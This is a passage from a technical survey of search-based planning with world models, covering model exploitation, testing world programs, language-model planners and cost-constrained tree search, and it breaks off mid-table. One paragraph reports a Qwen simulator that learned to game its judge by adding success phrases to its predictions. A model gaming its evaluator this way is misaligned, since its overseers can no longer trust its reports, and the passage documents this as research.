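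A second network learned which movements the operator tended to make. The search uses it to propose short sequences of movements, and each sequence becomes one branch of an MCTS tree. This lets the search handle a continuous range of movements and keeps it near situations in the video model's training data. A controller then follows the plan, checks the camera after every 0.4 seconds of movement, and calls the planner again if the arm strays too far from the plan.

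The main test was to push a T-shaped block to the centre of a board. Khorrambakht and colleagues compared the planner, over 100 starting positions, with two programs that imitate human demonstrations.

| Method | Block within 2.5 cm of the target | Within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with a reward learned from video | 69% | 97% |
| Search, with a reward based on distance | 52% | 91% |
| Diffusion Policy (imitation) | 49% | 88% |
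| ACT (imitation) | 32% | 60% |

These success rates were measured in the video model, not on the real arm. This guaranteed identical starting positions, but a plan that exploited a mistake in the model would count as a success. The search is especially vulnerable to such mistakes because it scores a node by the best of several simulated continuations, not their average. On the real arm, Khorrambakht and colleagues show runs from three starting positions. Planning took just under five minutes on average, so the method is currently too slow for a robot working near a forklift.

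### How search finds a model's mistakes

A model's errors don't cancel out in a search, even if it overestimates as often as it underestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5, and the model independently rates each at either 3 or 7 with equal probability. The planner picks the action with the highest estimate, which is 7 unless the model underrates all ten. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, so the estimate for the chosen action is almost always too high by 2.

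Researchers call this model exploitation. *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares it to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The planner produces similar inputs by accident, because it searches for those with the highest predicted reward.

One mistake in the crossing program shows how bad this can be. Suppose `next_state` checks only whether the robot has reached the far side, and not whether it has driven out in front of a forklift already at the crossing. When the robot does drive out in front of one, the model predicts that the forklift leaves and the robot is safely in the lane. The model is still correct for 17 of the 18 combinations of open state and action.

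If this robot starts at (near, 2) and is forbidden any action that could lead to a collision according to the model, it waits correctly while the forklift is at 2 and at 1. When the forklift reaches the crossing, the model gives advancing a value of 8 and waiting a value of 7, so the robot drives into the forklift. Since the forklift has to stop at the crossing before it leaves, every run in which the forklift gets there ends in a collision. The safety rule doesn't help because it relies on the same model.

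Small errors add up over a long plan. If each predicted step is correct with probability 0.99, and mistakes are independent, the probability that every step is correct is 0.90 for a ten-step plan and 0.61 for a fifty-step plan.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. If the agent can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, leaving aside cases in which all policies are equally good. Limiting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

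Many of these reversals involve tiny differences in value. The paper therefore asks when larger ones are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. No pair of policies can differ by more than ε in one direction under the model and by more than ε in the other direction in reality, provided that the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

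$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about nine times as far takes a model that is 100 times as accurate. The faulty crossing program has δ = 1 because it is completely wrong about one action in one state. Its safe horizon is only 2.

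In practice, planners exploit their models to varying degrees. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated their returns, by about 2 when looking ten steps ahead and about 2.5 when looking thirty steps ahead. The paper attributes this overestimation to how it trained the value function, and reports no evidence that adding gradient-based optimisation to sampling made the overestimation worse.

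### A model that passed every test

Lehrach and colleagues accept a program once it matches every recorded move. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines whether that is enough for planning.

The test game was their generalised chess, played on a 5 × 5 board, with one extra rule. If both generals are still alive after 100 plies, the player with more pieces wins. Games between competent planners last longer because neither side blunders early, so this rule decided about half of them, compared with 2.5% of random games.

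Aguilar Martín measured the effect of missing this rule alone by giving one planner a hand-written copy of the game without it. The opponent had the full rules, and both used 600 simulations per move. With a draw counted as half a win, the planner missing the rule scored 0.404 over 2,400 games, while a planner with the full rules scored 0.495 against the same opponent. The incomplete model was still correct for more than 98% of the states the planner visited.

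Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from a description that left out the rule. Nine passed a test on 40 random games, and in each of those tests the rule had not decided any game. These nine scored 0.345, compared with 0.499 for the full rules. When the description included the rule, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

If a rule comes up in a random game with probability $r$, then $N$ independent games all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$. Aguilar Martín combines this with the loss in score that the missing rule causes, called the play cost:

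$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - r)^N.$$

With a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 2.5%, the formula gives:

| Random test games | Chance that all miss the rule | Expected loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 80 | 13% | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0005 |

The probability is exact, but the loss in performance from the faulty model has to be measured by playing games. This loss can't exceed the probability that, at least once during a game, the search queries the model where it is wrong. Until that happens, a planner with the faulty model makes the same moves as one with the true model, provided both use the same random numbers.

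For the faulty crossing program, that probability is 1. In a random run from (near, 2), the robot drives out in front of a waiting forklift 6.6% of the time, so 20 test runs have a 25% chance of missing the mistake. A robot using the program would then make that mistake every time the forklift arrived.

Aguilar Martín chose the extra rule because it rarely came up but was decisive, and such rules may be uncommon. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected competent play came up in at least 12% of random games, so 40 test games would almost certainly reveal it. In tic-tac-toe, a program that passed the random test was also correct in all 5,478 reachable states.

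More test games reveal a missing rule, but they don't necessarily lead the language model to add it. In 120 further attempts, with 40 to 200 games to learn from, neither of two GPT-5.4 models wrote the rule, even when the error messages showed the correct result beside the wrong one. Giving them 54 real examples didn't work either, and artificial examples from positions that can't occur in play broke parts of the program that had been correct. Stating the rule in the description fixed the problem on the first attempt.

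A follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), qualifies this result using simulated physical systems. In one, a cart earns a small reward on its left and a larger one on its right, behind a wall. When the planner's model omitted the wall, the planner drove the cart into it and stayed there in every run.

In the simplest systems, GPT-5.x models worked out the missing rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the data included contact with the obstacle. But when the obstacle was a region of a plane, such as a disc, all 156 attempts failed. Language models can infer some rules from examples, but not yet reliably enough to make up for an incomplete description.

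### Testing where the planner goes

A faulty model can also pass when the game has hidden information, because a test that compares only moves and their results never calls the function that infers hidden states. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the description didn't say which square was hidden, the language model's program got every transition right but gave the correct observation only 2% of the time.

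Testing the inference function on random games may not be enough either. To show this, Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. On each of eight turns, a player has two moves, one of which loses immediately. Which move is safe depends on the player's type and the turn number, so a single safe move reveals the type to the opponent. After the last turn, each player guesses the other's type. If only one guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

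Two random players both survive to the guessing round in only 1 of 65,536 games, but competent players always do. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that was correct until the last round and then reported the opposite type. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games. A player using it lost all 1,200 games, while two players with correct functions always draw.

Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent planners exposed the error. Four of the 8,190 checks failed, so the test rejected the function. This stops anyone from using the function by mistake, although it doesn't repair it.

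The competent planners in this test used the true rules. If they had planned with the faulty model, they might have avoided the states in which it was wrong. In the crossing example, however, planning with the true rules can also hide the error. A competent robot waits whenever the forklift is at the crossing, so a recording of its moves never includes the one transition that the faulty program gets wrong. The test therefore has to check the moves played and also either every legal action in each visited state or the states that the search consults.

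Mixed testing also comes with a guarantee. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of $N$ test games come from a competent planner and the rest are random. If an inference function written before the tests passes them all, then with 95% confidence that planner will meet an error in at most $\ln(20)/(\lambda N)$ of its games. With 8,000 games, half of them from the competent planner, this limit is about 1 in 1,300. The guarantee covers only the planner that supplied the test games, because a different competent planner might visit other states.

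The same principle applies to learned models, and the planner's own experience can also be used to repair their errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planning pushes a model into states that were rare in its training data, and retrains the model on corrected versions of the trajectories that the planner produces. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) executes the plan after every iteration of a single search to show whether further optimisation is still improving the real result or only the predicted one.

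All of these checks need a source of correct answers. A referee program can supply them for a board game, but a warehouse has only its records and whatever trials its operators are willing to risk. Records of competent driving will rarely include a robot pulling out in front of a forklift, so someone has to write a rule for that case.

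## Searching when moves and outcomes are described in words

The crossing robot has two actions, and the forklift has at most three replies. A software agent that books flights or repairs code has too many possible actions and replies to list. It acts by writing text, clicking buttons and calling tools (programs such as a search engine or a payment service), and almost any web page or error message can come back. To look ahead, a planner needs another source of candidate actions, next states and scores. Since 2023, researchers have tried to get all three from a large language model.

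### From puzzles to websites

An early method, *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), searches for solutions to puzzles such as the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. A state is the set of numbers left, and a move is one equation. The search repeats three steps:

1. The language model reads the numbers that are left and proposes several equations.
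2. It rates each resulting set of numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether they can still make 24.
3. The program keeps the best-rated sets, drops the others and goes on to the next equation.

GPT-4 solved only 4% of these puzzles using chain of thought (writing out its reasoning in a single pass), according to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). Tree of Thoughts did significantly better on this puzzle and on two other tasks, creative writing and small crosswords. It also used far more computing. It made about 280 model calls per puzzle, four for each of about 70 nodes, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

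An ordinary program could solve the same puzzle without a language model by checking at most 3,888 sequences of equations (36 possible first equations, then 18, then 6). The result shows that search can make up for a language model's weak arithmetic, but it gives little evidence about problems whose rules nobody can write down. The puzzle also has no environment moves.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning, which uses the language model as a simulator too. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking coloured blocks, the model proposes an action such as picking up the orange block. It then writes a description of how the blocks would stand afterwards, and that description becomes the next state. Monte Carlo tree search decides which line to extend. The reward for each step has the form

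$$r = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha},$$

which, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), combines how likely the model finds the action with how much progress it makes. With α = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6, while 0.9 and 0.01 give about 0.09, so a step has to do reasonably well on both.

The same model proposes the action, predicts its result and scores it, so a single error can affect all three steps. If the model fails to account for a second block on top of the orange one, it may propose moving the orange block, which is illegal, then describe the move as successful and score it highly.

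WebDreamer applies this approach to websites. The language model suggests several clicks, describes the page that each would probably lead to and scores the descriptions. The agent then makes the highest-scoring click on the actual site. Language Agent Tree Search instead gets its next states by acting in the environment and reading the response. A language model still proposes the actions and scores the states, but it doesn't have to predict the states. The search therefore needs a real response for every node and a way to return to earlier states.

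### Why MCTS did not help train DeepSeek-R1

In Go, AlphaZero's search gave the network a better target for every move, whereas language models that learn to reason usually get one signal, for the final answer. In the introduction to his Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Eric Jang, Dwarkesh Patel notes that this simple kind of training requires identifying which of more than 100,000 tokens produced the right answer. A search that improved each step of the reasoning would avoid this problem.

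DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried using Monte Carlo tree search while developing R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could treat them separately. The search, guided by a value model trained beforehand, then looked for answers to a collection of questions. The researchers trained both models on those answers and repeated the cycle.

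DeepSeek ran into two difficulties when it scaled this up. First, there were too many possible steps to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible steps of 20 tokens, and even the sensible ones are far too many to list. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but the search could then get stuck on a line of reasoning that was better than similar ones but not the best. Second, the value model had to score unfinished reasoning at every step, and DeepSeek could not train it well enough for the cycle to keep improving, as AlphaGo's had.

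Jang's explanation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 overlaps with theirs but also identifies a problem with the selection rule. PUCT, the rule AlphaZero uses, favours actions that the search has tried less often than their probabilities would suggest. A language model will almost never produce the same step twice. If 20 simulations from one state give 20 differently worded steps, each has a single visit, so the visit counts carry no information. The planner then has only one evaluation of each step, from a value model that may be poor.

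Progressive widening would force repeat visits by limiting how many steps the search considers. But the step that solves the problem may then be left out. DeepSeek had a similar problem. Jang also suspects that PUCT is too greedy for language, since it may favour thoughts that are obviously correct but don't lead to a solution.

DeepSeek's researchers say that MCTS can still improve a finished model's answers if it is paired with a good value model, and Jang says "the jury is still out" on the method.

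R1 learned to do some searching within a single text, where it can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. Combining independent attempts improves its accuracy further. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1 answered 79.8% of the questions correctly in one attempt and 86.7% by majority vote. For 90.0% of the questions, at least one of 64 attempts was right. A tree search that only picked the best of those attempts could therefore gain at most 3.3 points over voting. A larger gain would require solving questions that all 64 attempts got wrong.

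### Where tree search is still in use

*DeepSearch* (2025) later put MCTS back into the training of reasoning models. Each node is a stretch of 256 tokens, and an answer can have up to 16,384 tokens, so a path through the tree has at most 64 steps. In tests of four lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best balance. Longer stretches left fewer places to branch, which made the search less likely to find a correct solution. The size of a move is therefore a setting to tune, unlike in Go, where the rules fix it.

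Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that AlphaZero-style search at answer time became less accurate as its budget grew, on both the Game of 24 and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This resembles the lookahead pathology in UCT, although the cause may be different. Their remedy replaces PUCT and its random noise with a procedure built on sequential halving. In its basic form, sequential halving starts with a fixed set of candidates and splits the budget evenly across rounds. Each round divides its share equally among the remaining candidates, then drops the worse half. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, and the last two get eight each in the fourth. Every candidate is simulated at least once, and the planner never has to balance a visit bonus against an unreliable score.

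MCTS fits better where the moves form a list. Wu, Guo and Li (2026), in *Lookahead-R*, use it to find the right tool for a request in a large catalogue. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on records of real tool calls. For any proposed call, it predicts the response (for example, an error about a missing year), how useful the response would be, the risk of failure and the delay. The search picks the tool with the highest

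$$\bar V - \lambda \bar R + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n} - \beta \bar C,$$

where $\bar V$, $\bar R$ and $\bar C$ are the average predicted usefulness, risk and cost. The middle term is the usual PUCT bonus, and λ and β set the weight of risk and cost. A call that fails counts as using up the whole time budget, so the search soon abandons tools that look relevant but don't work.

On the hardest test, the method scored 91.40 out of 100 for how well it ranked its top five tools, against 90.16 for the best earlier system. That is a small gain for a much more complicated method. Its main advantage is that it makes no real tool calls during the search. *MARVEL* (2026), a research assistant, breaks a technical question into sub-questions and uses MCTS to spend more computing on those that look most promising.

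### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, the search has exact rules even though the moves are still text. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The state is the list of statements still to prove, called goals. A move is a tactic, a short command such as one that splits a goal into cases. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the exact goals that remain, so the planner doesn't need to predict the next state. It can also return freely to any earlier state.

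Suppose the goal is to show that $n(n+1)$ is even for every whole number $n$. Splitting on whether $n$ is even or odd leaves two goals, and the proof needs both. A tactic is therefore only as good as the hardest goal it leaves. The tree alternates like the one for the crossing, because the prover chooses one tactic but has to prove every goal it leaves, just as the robot has to deal with every move by the forklift. A finished proof is a subtree with the same shape as the plans that Sifakis asks for.

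DeepMind's AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each state is, while Lean supplies the next states and checks the finished proof. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Search in Lean is still broad, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression and the network has to sample a few of infinitely many options. But Lean verifies each proof, so an argument that only sounds convincing can't enter the training data as a success. Jang likewise told the Dwarkesh Podcast that mathematics suits search better than, say, a business negotiation, because its structure is more rigid and a solver can back up and see which paths look good.

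### How well language models predict what happens next

Most environments have no equivalent of Lean, so the quality of the search depends on the simulator. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately language models simulate five text environments. Each model received the history of a task and the next action, and its prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the real response, including whether the task was complete. They gave seven commercial models three examples each, and trained two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment, or on 160,000 single calls for the tool environment.

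| Environment | Best commercial model, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching lowers the TextWorld figures because two descriptions of the same room can differ in wording. For StableToolBench, the trained model's predictions overlapped with the real responses by 79% when scored word by word rather than by exact match. Even so, training on the environment's own records makes a small model almost perfect at predicting responses produced by fixed rules. It works less well when the response depends on the contents of a shop or database that the model has never seen.

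Newer models show the same pattern. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared simulators on 2,170 real interactions in seven kinds of environment. A language model judged each prediction against the true response. The scores are out of 100 but are not percentages of correct answers. The best scores were about 70 for tool calls and operating systems, 68 for software engineering and 59 for command lines, but only 38 for web search. The team's own large model, which was trained for this task, averaged 58.7 overall, and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3.

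The Qwen team also saw a model learn to exploit the judge during training. It began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. This would be especially harmful in a planner, because every simulated action would appear to work. The team countered it partly by using automatic checks with a fixed right answer for some of the training data.

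A perfect simulator doesn't guarantee good planning either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can read images, giving each an exact copy of its environment where it could try any action before taking it. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most models did worse on average with the simulator than without it. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases. When models did use it, they often simulated the wrong action, misread the outcome or failed to act on it.

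This is an argument for the older design, in which a search program decides what to simulate and combines the results by a fixed rule, so the language model only has to propose moves and predict their outcomes.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A chess program can take back a simulated move because the move changed nothing outside its memory. Language Agent Tree Search acts in the environment itself, so it must restore the earlier state before trying a second branch. An agent that repairs code inside a sealed copy of a computer can do this easily by saving a snapshot and reloading it. But an agent can't save a snapshot of a live website. It can return to the previous page, but it can't unsend an email, and someone else may buy the last seat on a flight while it explores. Searching this way in the crossing would mean testing "advance" at (near, 2) by driving into the lane.

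A compromise that needs less computation is to act normally and simulate only the step that can't be undone. Li and colleagues tested this in WebShop, where buying a product ends the task. Before each purchase, a trained simulator predicted whether it would succeed. If the simulator predicted failure, the agent kept shopping, up to a fixed number of checks.

| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
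|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

All seven agents that Li and colleagues tested succeeded more often with the check, though the two strongest gained at most four points. More checks didn't always help. The researchers attribute this to the record of repeated checks, which changes the text the agent works from and so its behaviour.

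The check makes mistakes less common, but the simulator that approves the purchase can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 35% of the tasks at its best setting. That failure rate may be acceptable for a shopping test, but an agent that must never send money to the wrong account needs a limit that doesn't depend on a prediction.

### Are the plans only sequences?

Sifakis argues that planners based on chain of thought or Tree of Thoughts produce a linear sequence of actions. Tree of Thoughts considers many branches, but the environment doesn't respond during the search. He concludes that such planners are good enough for planning a trip or scheduling a meeting, but can't produce plans that react to events as they happen.

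This is a fair description of Tree of Thoughts, whose solution to the Game of 24 is three equations in a fixed order. Many later agents instead choose one action, carry it out, read the result and choose again. Qian and colleagues represent such an agent as a function that maps everything that has happened so far to the next action, which makes it a policy.

Experiments by Li and colleagues give a rough measure of how much this matters. Their agents first worked in the real environments and read every response. The same agents then worked in the trained simulator, and the researchers replayed those actions in the same order in the real environment, where the agents could not react to the responses. The table gives average success rates for seven agents.

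| Environment | Reacting to each real response | Replaying a fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% |

When the simulator is nearly perfect, a fixed sequence does almost as well. In the shop, it succeeds a third less often because the agent planned around products that the real search didn't return. GPT-4o's replayed plans initially succeeded 56% as often as its live runs, but almost as often when the simulation started from real search results. A linear plan is therefore adequate to the extent that the planner can predict the responses, which supports Sifakis's view of when such plans are suitable.

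The live agents did react to what they found, so Sifakis's description doesn't fit them. But nothing in the four environments changes between the agent's actions. Sifakis has harder cases in mind, such as an estate agent dealing with changing prices and other people's decisions. The evidence for such cases is less favourable to language models. Schneider and colleagues found that a small model did badly once its games no longer paused for its moves, though further training helped.

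Replanning also doesn't guarantee that the agent will have a good action available when it needs one. In the two-cell lane, a robot that looks only one round ahead can set off and then have no safe action left, however quickly it replans. A policy worked out beforehand for every reply from the environment would have kept it on the near side. A replanning agent has to handle only the sequence of replies that occurs, but a guarantee has to cover all 243 sequences that can occur over five rounds with three possible replies in each.

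Agents that work in words face a further obstacle, because nobody can list every reply the environment might give. The simulators above predict one response at a time. A planner could ask for ten different responses and prepare for each, but a website might return one that isn't among them.

Language models can produce a complete policy when the rules are formal. In *Natural Synthesis*, GPT-5.5 wrote controllers that a model checker proved correct. Sifakis's claim about what current AI can plan is therefore too broad. It is much closer to the truth for agents on the open web, where a language model could write a policy but there is no list of possible replies to check it against.

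## Adding safety constraints to the search

A search that maximises average reward will choose an action with a small chance of disaster if the reward is high enough. At (near, 2), with the usual forklift probabilities, the crossing robot advances, which gives an expected total reward of 7.1 but causes a collision in one run in ten. Waiting until the forklift has gone would give 2.625 with no risk. A designer who wants fewer collisions can penalise them, limit their expected number, limit how bad the worst outcomes can be, or forbid every action that could cause one. Starting from (near, 2), the robot behaves quite differently depending on the rule.

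### Charging for collisions

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty $P$ from the reward whenever the robot collides. Advancing is then worth

$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times (-1 - P) = 7.1 - 0.1P,$$

and waiting is still worth 2.625. The two are equal at $P = 44.75$. With a smaller penalty, the robot drives out as before and still collides in one run in ten. With a larger one, it waits.

To find that number, the designer has to know how often the forklift moves two cells, because preventing a rarer accident requires a larger penalty. If the forklift moved two cells in 1% of rounds instead of 10%, and one cell in 39%, the robot would gamble under any penalty below about 585.

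Very large penalties work poorly in Monte Carlo tree search for two reasons. First, a penalty of any size has no effect until a simulation ends in a collision. If advancing causes a collision 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 simulations of advancing include no collisions. Second, UCT scales all totals to the range 0–1. With a penalty of 1,000, one extra round changes the scaled total by about 0.001, so the exploration bonus outweighs the difference between a quick crossing and a slow one.

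Planning for the worst case doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a minimax planner looks 50 rounds ahead, counts nothing after that, and faces a penalty of 40. If it advances, the worst reply gives −1 − 40 = −41. If it waits, the forklift may stand still for all 50 rounds, which gives −50, so the planner advances. With a horizon of 30 rounds, waiting would give −30 at worst, and the planner would wait.

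Worst-case planning is safe only if the planner removes every action that could break the invariant before comparing the scores of the remaining actions.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps costs separate from rewards. The agent maximises expected reward while its expected cost stays within a limit Δ:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \leq \Delta.$$

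Suppose a collision costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and Δ is 0.05. Always advancing from (near, 2) has an expected cost of 0.1, which is over the limit. Always waiting leaves the whole allowance unused. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, then either advance immediately or wait until the forklift has gone:

$$0.5 \times 7.1 + 0.5 \times 2.625 \approx 4.86.$$

The limit works as a budget for collisions, and the robot uses all of it. That is reasonable when the limit applies to fuel or late deliveries, but it is a poor way to protect a forklift driver, because the robot deliberately drives out in half its runs.

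The robot also has to update its limit after each choice. Suppose the coin lands on "wait", the forklift stands still, and the robot plans again with a fresh limit of 0.05, so it tosses the coin again. If it does this every time the forklift stays at 2, it advances in 71% of runs and collides in 7.1%. To stay within the original limit, it must continue with a limit of 0.1 after choosing to advance and 0 after choosing to wait.

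### Searching with a single price

CC-POMCP, which Lee and colleagues published in 2018, adds a cost limit to Monte Carlo tree search. It was designed for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the whole state. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but adjusts the penalty during the search. If $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ are a policy's expected reward and cost, the problem becomes

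$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0} \max_\pi \left[\, R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - \Delta) \,\right].$$

The search chooses actions by reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a multiplier. It raises λ when the estimated cost at the root exceeds the limit and lowers λ when the estimate is below the limit. In the crossing example, the search favours advancing at λ = 40, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 50 it favours waiting, so λ falls. λ should settle near 44.75, where the two actions are equally good. According to *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022), the planner then solves a linear program to decide how to mix the nearly tied actions.

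*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in CC-POMCP. First, λ can take a long time to settle, and until it does, the search gathers data with a policy that is too cautious or too reckless. Second, CC-POMCP updates the remaining budget without accounting for the outcome of the action.

Their example has a cost limit of 0.5 and an action that leads to one of two states with equal chance. In the first state, the agent always incurs a cost of 1. To stay within the limit on average, it must incur no cost in the second. CC-POMCP keeps the limit at 0.5 in both states and incurs a cost of 0.5 in the second, so the expected total cost is 0.75.

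Using a single penalty multiplier for the whole tree can also make the search miss good plans. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) describes a case in which the search never explores the best later action because that action requires a different multiplier from the one that guides the first move. The paper proposes giving each node its own multiplier, based on the budget left at that point.

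The 2022 work on continuous spaces found that passing simulated costs up the tree also made policies too conservative, probably because the averages included unsafe actions that the search had tried only for exploration.

RAMCP, which Chatterjee and colleagues also published in 2018, grows an ordinary UCT tree for reward alone, then solves a linear program over that tree to find the best mixture of actions within the cost limit. Because the search ignores costs, the tree may contain too little information about the safe options. In the earlier example, UCT used only about 98 of its first 1,000 simulations to try waiting, but a robot with a tight limit most needs an accurate estimate of waiting. Kurečka and colleagues also found that RAMCP's budget could grow so much after an update that the limit no longer had any effect.

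### Keeping the whole trade-off

Kurečka and colleagues' planner, Threshold UCT, stores a Pareto curve at each node instead of a single penalty weight. The curve gives the highest reward available for each level of expected cost. At (near, 2), it is a straight line from (0, 2.625) to (0.1, 7.1), because the robot can mix waiting and advancing in any proportion.

The planner works as follows:

1. It estimates a cost and a reward for each new leaf, usually with a playout. It also adds the point (0, 0), so that a bad playout doesn't make a safe branch look hopeless.
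2. It passes the curves up the tree. An action's curve is the average of the curves of its possible next states, weighted by probability, plus the immediate cost and reward. A state's curve keeps the best combinations that its actions offer.
3. At each decision, it finds the corner points of the curve on either side of the limit and mixes their actions so that the expected cost equals the limit. If every option costs too much, it picks the cheapest. If every option is affordable, it picks the one with the highest reward.
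4. After acting, it gives the new state the share of the budget that the plan had assigned to that outcome.

With a limit of 0.05, this gives the coin toss and the correct budget after either result.

Kurečka and colleagues proved that if some policy meets the cost limit Δ, then for any ε above zero, some number of simulations per decision keeps the expected cost at or below Δ + ε. The theorem doesn't give that number or guarantee a good reward. Because the bound applies to the average over many runs and allows an excess of ε, even a limit of zero doesn't guarantee that a given run is free of collisions.

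They tested the three planners on grid maps with gold and traps, and on a model of midtown Manhattan with 250 junctions and about 10<sup>21</sup> states. In one set of grid problems, a trap could destroy the robot, while in another it only added a fixed cost. In Manhattan, the agent could accept or refuse maintenance jobs. It earned 1 for reaching an accepted job and incurred a cost of 0.1 for arriving late.

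The table gives the share of configurations in which the average cost over 300 runs was within the limit. The figures in brackets are for a looser test, which required statistical evidence that the true expected cost was no more than 0.05 above the limit.

| Problem | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal traps, small maps (about 10<sup>3</sup> states) | 78% (87%) | 59% (64%) | 69% (79%) |
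| Fatal traps, large maps (about 10<sup>17</sup> states) | 76% (94%) | 77% (94%) | 40% (59%) |
| Non-fatal traps, small maps | 96% (99%) | 92% (97%) | 70% (90%) |
| Non-fatal traps, large maps | 81% (100%) | 91% (100%) | 52% (67%) |
| Manhattan | 75% (100%) | 94% (100%) | 25% (45%) |

CC-POMCP refused almost all the jobs in Manhattan, which makes it look like the safest planner there. Where CC-POMCP and Threshold UCT both passed the looser test, Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. The Manhattan simulator was slow, so all three planners ran only about 350 to 430 simulations per decision there.

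Even with a limit of zero, a robot that was destroyed by traps in 2% of its runs could still pass the looser test. By the stricter measure, Threshold UCT exceeded the limit in about a quarter of the Manhattan configurations. These results are good for controlling an average but would be poor for preventing accidents.

### Cutting branches with a learned critic

Another approach is to learn before deployment which actions are likely to be too costly. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) introduced a planner in which a group of neural networks, called a safety critic, predicts the future cost of each action. The networks learn from a detailed simulator that would be too slow to use during the search.

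The training data has to include states where the choice of action decides whether the agent stays within its limit. Parthasarathy and colleagues gather such data by running the agent with many different safety penalties, so some runs are cautious and others reckless. They then train the critic, test it in the detailed simulator, and repeat until the agent stays within the limit.

During the search, the planner adds the cost already incurred along a branch to the critic's prediction and removes the branch if the total is over the limit. With a limit of 0.05 in the crossing and an accurate critic, the planner would remove "advance" at (near, 2), so the robot would wait every time instead of tossing a coin. If the critic predicted 0.04 instead of 0.1, the planner would keep the branch.

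Their main test was Rocksample, in which a rover collects valuable rocks and incurs a cost each time it uses its sensor. They compared the planner with CC-MCP, a version of CC-POMCP for agents that can see the whole state.

| Grid and rocks | C-MCTS, 1,024 simulations | CC-MCP, 1,048,576 simulations |
|---|---|---|
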